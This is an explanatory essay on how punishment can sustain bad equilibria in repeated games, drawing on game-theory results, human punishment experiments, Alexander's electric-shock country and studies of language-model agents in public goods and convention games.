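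The idea of the proof is that a player stuck in a bad equilibrium could pretend to be an automaton that always takes the good action. The other player would try to work out which automaton this was and then respond with the good action too. The short memory is essential because experimenting with an automaton that might punish a past action forever could be too dangerous.

This theorem doesn't cover the dial game, for two reasons. First, the target rule requires unlimited memory. After a thousand rounds in which everyone chose 99, the target is 99 if it was 99 when those rounds began, and 100 if it was 100. Second, the dial game has more than two players. Aumann and Sorin report that their result fails with three or more, because any two can use each other's actions as a record of a grudge against the third.

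Anderlini and Sabourian (1997), in *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games*, proved a result for any finite number of players. Their players don't discount the future and use only strategies that a computer program could carry out. Each player also allows for a sufficiently wide range of computable mistakes by the others. As the mistakes become rare, the best payoff is the only equilibrium payoff left.

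The players get there by signalling in turn. A player can show that it will cooperate by going through a long list of uncooperative programs and, in each round, doing something the next program on the list would not have done. By the end, the others have ruled out so many uncooperative programs that they are nearly sure they face a cooperative one. Once 99 prisoners have signalled, the hundredth's best choice is to cooperate. The ninety-ninth can foresee this, which gives it a reason to signal, and the same argument works back to the first.

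Other results are less encouraging. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, considered games where one player might be committed to the best action. Even as players become very patient, some equilibria hold this player close to the minmax payoff if the chance of commitment is small enough. So the prisoners can stay in the bad equilibrium even if they suspect that one of them might be permanently set to 30.

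*Cooperation and Punishment* (Evans and Thomas, 2000) finds that when players don't discount future payoffs, the strong positive results require the possible types to include "draconian" ones, which are prepared to punish as severely as the game allows. With the right draconian strategy among them, a good outcome is guaranteed. The paper also argues that an earlier two-player version of Anderlini and Sabourian's theorem depended on its restrictions on beliefs rather than on computability. Whether uncertainty lets the prisoners escape the equilibrium therefore depends on which unusual types of opponent they consider possible.

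### Solomonoff induction and grains of truth

Neal suggests adding Solomonoff induction to Nash equilibrium, which is difficult because the other players are learning too. A player who considers every computable strategy and responds optimally generally ends up with a strategy that isn't computable, so the other players haven't considered it.

Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players in a repeated game will eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, and for a long time nobody could solve it.

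*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the optimal responses to beliefs about the class. Taylor, who wrote the dialogue, is a co-author. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle themselves. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Players with beliefs about this class eventually play almost as they would in some approximate Nash equilibrium.

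This solves the problem of learning to predict each other, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach, and the hell is a possible outcome because it is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each prisoner initially gives each of the others a 99.99% probability of following the target rule, with the remaining probability spread over every other strategy in the class. Each prisoner expects to do worse by turning the dial down, so everyone chooses 99. Nobody ever tests the threat, and nothing that happens afterwards counts against the rule. Their predictions are accurate, and the room stays at 99 degrees.

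More patient prisoners might accept a hotter round or two in order to experiment. Wyeth and colleagues also analyse players who explore using Thompson sampling. Such a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. These players can learn even if they don't know what game they are in or that the other players exist. But this theorem, too, guarantees only that each player's strategy becomes close to a best response to the others' strategies, which is already the case when everyone obeys at 99.

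## What does it show about punishment, social traps and AI agents?

Neal concludes from the prisoners that punishment is useless, because it adds bad equilibria but no good ones. This is right for infinitely patient players who can already reach the best outcome without it. Less patient players sometimes need a harsher penalty than the original game offers to reach it.

### A game in which punishment helps

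Take the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which players can sustain constant cooperation only if δ is at least 1/2. Now add a third action, "punish", which works like defection but costs its user 1 more and the other player 2 more. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Punish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
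| Punish | 2, −2 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Defecting is still the best choice in a single round, whatever the other player does. But the players can now follow a rule like the prisoners' rule. They cooperate until someone breaks the rule, then both punish for one round, which gives them −2 each, and then cooperate again. If either skips the punishment, both should punish in the next round instead.

A player who defects during cooperation gets 3 instead of 2 now, but −2 instead of 2 in the next round. A player who defects when punishment is due gets −1 instead of −2 now, with the same loss in the next round. Either way the player gains 1 and loses 4δ, so the rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 1/4. At δ = 0.3, the extra action lets players cooperate in every round, which they couldn't do without it.

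The extra action also lowers the minmax payoff from 1 to −1, since the best reply to someone who always punishes is to defect. If δ is at least 1/2, the pair can get stuck alternating between a round of mutual punishment and a round of mutual defection, because anyone who skips a punishment round causes another one. Each player then averages −0.5. Players that patient could cooperate without the extra action, so for them it only adds ways to do badly, as Neal says.

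Group size matters as well as patience. *When Punishment Pays* argues that pairs are the wrong place to look for the benefits of punishment, because a player in a pair can already retaliate by defecting. In a larger group, defecting also hurts the people who cooperated. Suppose four people can each put 20 tokens into a common project, and every token put in pays 0.4 tokens to each of them. Someone who withholds 20 tokens to get back at one freeloader costs each of the other three 8 tokens, while a fine would hit only the freeloader.

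The experiments fit this difference between pairs and groups. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a punishment option. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation. In the group experiment in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, groups with costly punishment at first earned less than groups that could only express disapproval, but their earnings rose over the rounds, while those of groups with no sanctions stayed flat.

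### Punishing people who help

Critics of the dial game objected that the terrible result is unsurprising, because the prisoners punish someone for cooling the room. One of them asked whether punishing bad behaviour also has bad results.

It can, as a reader of the follow-up post pointed out. Suppose two players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma plan to defect forever after any defection. If each defects by accident in 1% of rounds, cooperation has an 87% chance of ending for good within a hundred rounds. Under the one-round punishment described above, each player loses only 4 points in the round after the accident, and then both go back to cooperating.

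Another commenter questioned whether turning down a dial counts as good behaviour. A prisoner who knows the rule can predict that turning it down will hurt everyone, although the harm comes only from the rule.

jessicata replied that the example was partly meant to show that bad equilibria affect even common-payoff games, where nobody can single out anyone else for reward or punishment. The example does show that. But because every penalty in the dial game falls on everyone, the game is a poor model of most real punishment, which has a target.

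### The country of electric shocks

Both posts reminded readers of a country in Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Its citizens must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. If anyone disobeys, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them, all the others must unite to kill that person. Everyone hates the system but keeps it going because they fear the others.

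As in the dial game, people enforce the rule because others would punish them if they didn't. But Alexander's system is much harder to leave because its penalty falls on individuals. Two prisoners who rebel together are immediately better off, whereas two citizens who do so both die unless enough others join in to protect them. All hundred prisoners would gain by agreeing to skip the hot round after a violation, but when a citizen refuses the shocks, only that citizen gains from forgiveness. The ban on criticism also makes it dangerous to propose a change.

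One of jessicata's critics suggested a similar fix for the dial game, in which players could accept a small loss to hurt a chosen player a lot. They would punish rebels, people who don't punish rebels, and so on. The critic thought this would make a fairly robust hell, and added that real societies partly work this way, though usually to support useful norms.

Alexander's penalty has a limit too. A commenter noted that some people would rather die than endure the shocks. They can choose death by disobeying, and no equilibrium can give people less than they can guarantee themselves, so the shocks would have to be milder.

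Another commenter objected that pointless rules in real life rarely survive on threats alone. Some people sincerely believe in them, following them marks you as a member of the group, and habit can make them unpleasant to give up. This is a good objection to treating either story as a full explanation of a real custom, but threats may still be part of it. A commenter gave honour killings as an example, in which parents kill their children partly because they expect punishment if they don't.

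Most of the other traps in Alexander's essay are competitive races. A factory owner who raises wages loses customers to cheaper rivals, and a country that disarms risks invasion by a neighbour that didn't. Their rivals gain by taking advantage of them, so nobody has to punish them. In the dial game, by contrast, turning down the dial is best for the prisoner in any single round and for everyone else.

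The two kinds of trap therefore need different remedies. If everyone forgot the past and stopped punishing, the prisoners would turn their dials to 30, but rival countries would still have a reason to arm. Stopping an arms race may even require more enforcement, such as penalties for breaking a treaty, so Neal's advice to give up punishment could make the race worse.

### What groups of people do

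Boyd and Richerson anticipated much of this in a 1992 theoretical paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. They argued that strong enough punishment can sustain any norm, however foolish.

That leaves the question of who will punish. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who punish make themselves worse off to benefit the whole group, and others can share the benefit without punishing anyone. jessicata's rule deals with this by treating a failure to punish as a new violation.

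Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues tested whether real people would enforce a harmful norm. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), they put students in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a student could contribute up to 20 units to a group account. Each unit contributed paid every member 0.2 units, so the group got back only 0.8 units in total and did best when nobody contributed.

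Without punishment, the students contributed an average of 0.7 units per round. When they could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member, the average rose to 3.4. The extra contributions cost each student 10.8 units over the game, before counting what they spent on punishment. Most of the punishment came from high contributors and fell on low ones. Revenge was unlikely to be the reason, because students didn't learn who had punished them and the labels identifying players changed every round.

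In a second experiment, other students rated how socially appropriate each contribution was and were rewarded for matching the most common answer. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Students who had seen a group with a lot of punishment tended to judge contributing nothing more harshly.

This experiment is the closest human parallel here to the dial game, because people paid to enforce behaviour that made their group poorer. It suggests how such enforcement could start without a sadistic ruler. Abbink and colleagues think the students applied familiar ideas of fairness or generosity, which make sense in games where contributions help the group. The freezing room that a LessWrong commenter imagined has a similar history.

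But a contributor in this experiment helped the other three members, who gained 0.6 units between them while the contributor lost 0.8. Someone who contributed nothing could therefore look like a freeloader, unlike a prisoner who cools the room for everyone. The students also stayed far from the worst outcome, a contribution of 20.

Removing punishment may not be enough to prevent harmful norms. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) used a game in which contributions reduced the group's total payoff, and found that people contributed more when they could reward each other.

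People sometimes punish those who help them. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds of the project game described above. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens instead of 20. In one version, a student could also pay 1 token to remove 3 from another member.

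In some cities, such as Boston and Melbourne, students mostly punished people who had contributed less than the punisher. In others, such as Muscat and Athens, they also punished people who had contributed as much or more. Some groups punished these contributors as harshly as freeloaders. In the version with punishment, average contributions ranged across cities from 29% to 90% of the tokens. They were lower where students punished generous contributors more, and in some places punishing generous contributors cancelled out the benefit of having punishment.

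The motive was probably often revenge, since across the whole sample, students who had received more punishment in one round punished good contributors more in the next. The prisoners' rule, by contrast, requires no anger and works because everyone can predict the penalty. The experiment shows that punishment of helpful people is common in some places and reduces cooperation, though it doesn't show a group settling on a harmful target and punishing everyone who falls short of it.

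### AI agents

All the players in the dial game want exactly the same thing, yet the game has a terrible equilibrium. Giving every AI agent in a group the same goal therefore doesn't rule out such an equilibrium.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example that is in some ways more worrying. Two AI agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their part of a service, and the whole service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if that agent chose the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, they get 9 each. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each.

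These agents have nearly the same interests, and allowing more quality levels can make the bonus an arbitrarily small part of the stakes. The trap is a race, so it doesn't require threats or repetition. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms to end up in it. The dial game has many equilibria, and the simple learning agents in the commenter's simulation found the best one.

AI agents may also be able to read each other's code, and Conitzer and Oesterheld describe how this can help them cooperate. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. If both do, neither player gains by submitting a different program instead.

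The same trick can produce the hell in a single round. Suppose all hundred players submit a program that chooses 99 if all the programs are identical and 100 otherwise. If one player submits something else, they get 99.3 degrees at best, so nobody gains by switching alone, however impatient they are. Two players who switched together could lower the temperature to 98.6.

A hundred copies of the same AI might escape by a different argument. If each copy expects the others to choose whatever it chooses, then choosing 30 is better than choosing 99. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to choose 30. It is under evidential decision theory, because a copy's choice is evidence of what the others will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause theirs.

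Experiments with language models have so far tested parts of this story, mostly using small models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model play the game that Herrmann and colleagues gave to students. Punishment lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20.

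Agents who contributed more received more punishment at three of the six sizes, but at the largest size it was those who contributed less. Teo regards this pattern as unstable, since it also changed with the wording of the instructions. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to what it dealt out in the next, so the models weren't taking revenge as the students had. The prisoners' rule depends on players responding consistently to the previous round, and these agents showed little sign of doing so.

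*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found something similar with other models. Adding punishment to a four-player contribution game lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by about half of what the agents could give. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. Punishment made these groups worse off by discouraging contributions, whereas the prisoners' threats make everyone comply.

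More capable models don't necessarily cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied public goods games in which agents could punish or reward each other. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), conventional language models contributed 69–94%, while reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed 27–63% and decided to freeload through explicit reasoning. In a group where everyone had contributed fully, one agent decided to reward all the others equally. That is a friendlier use of sanctions than the prisoners', but since nobody had broken the norm, it is little evidence of how the agent would treat someone who did.

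Other experiments measure how easily a few agents can overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues reported in 2025 that populations of language models develop shared conventions, and that these have tipping points. Bin Tareaf tested this with 24 agents who met in random pairs and tried to propose the same name from a list of ten. Ten of the twelve models usually settled on a convention, partly because copies of a model tend to prefer the same name. When each agent saw the list in its own random order, most models still converged but took longer.

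Bin Tareaf then added a minority committed to a different name. Two models switched in at least half the runs when the minority was 20% of the population, two needed 30%, three needed 40%, and two didn't switch even at 40%. In human groups the threshold is about 21–25%. So conventions among AI agents can survive a lot of dissent even if nobody punishes the dissenters. But no name was worse than another, and an agent who switched early failed to match. In the dial game, two permanent rebels are enough to make rebelling worthwhile, and every prisoner would like the rebels to succeed.

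Agents who write their own rules seem unlikely to choose anything like the prisoners' rule. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language models discussed what rules their group should have, in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but only ones that an overseer or the simulation would administer. An evolutionary search over rule sets, however, did produce a rule under which agents punish each other at a loss to themselves. A search like this would reject a target of 99 degrees if it favours rules that make the group better off, but it might not if it favours rules merely because agents obey them.
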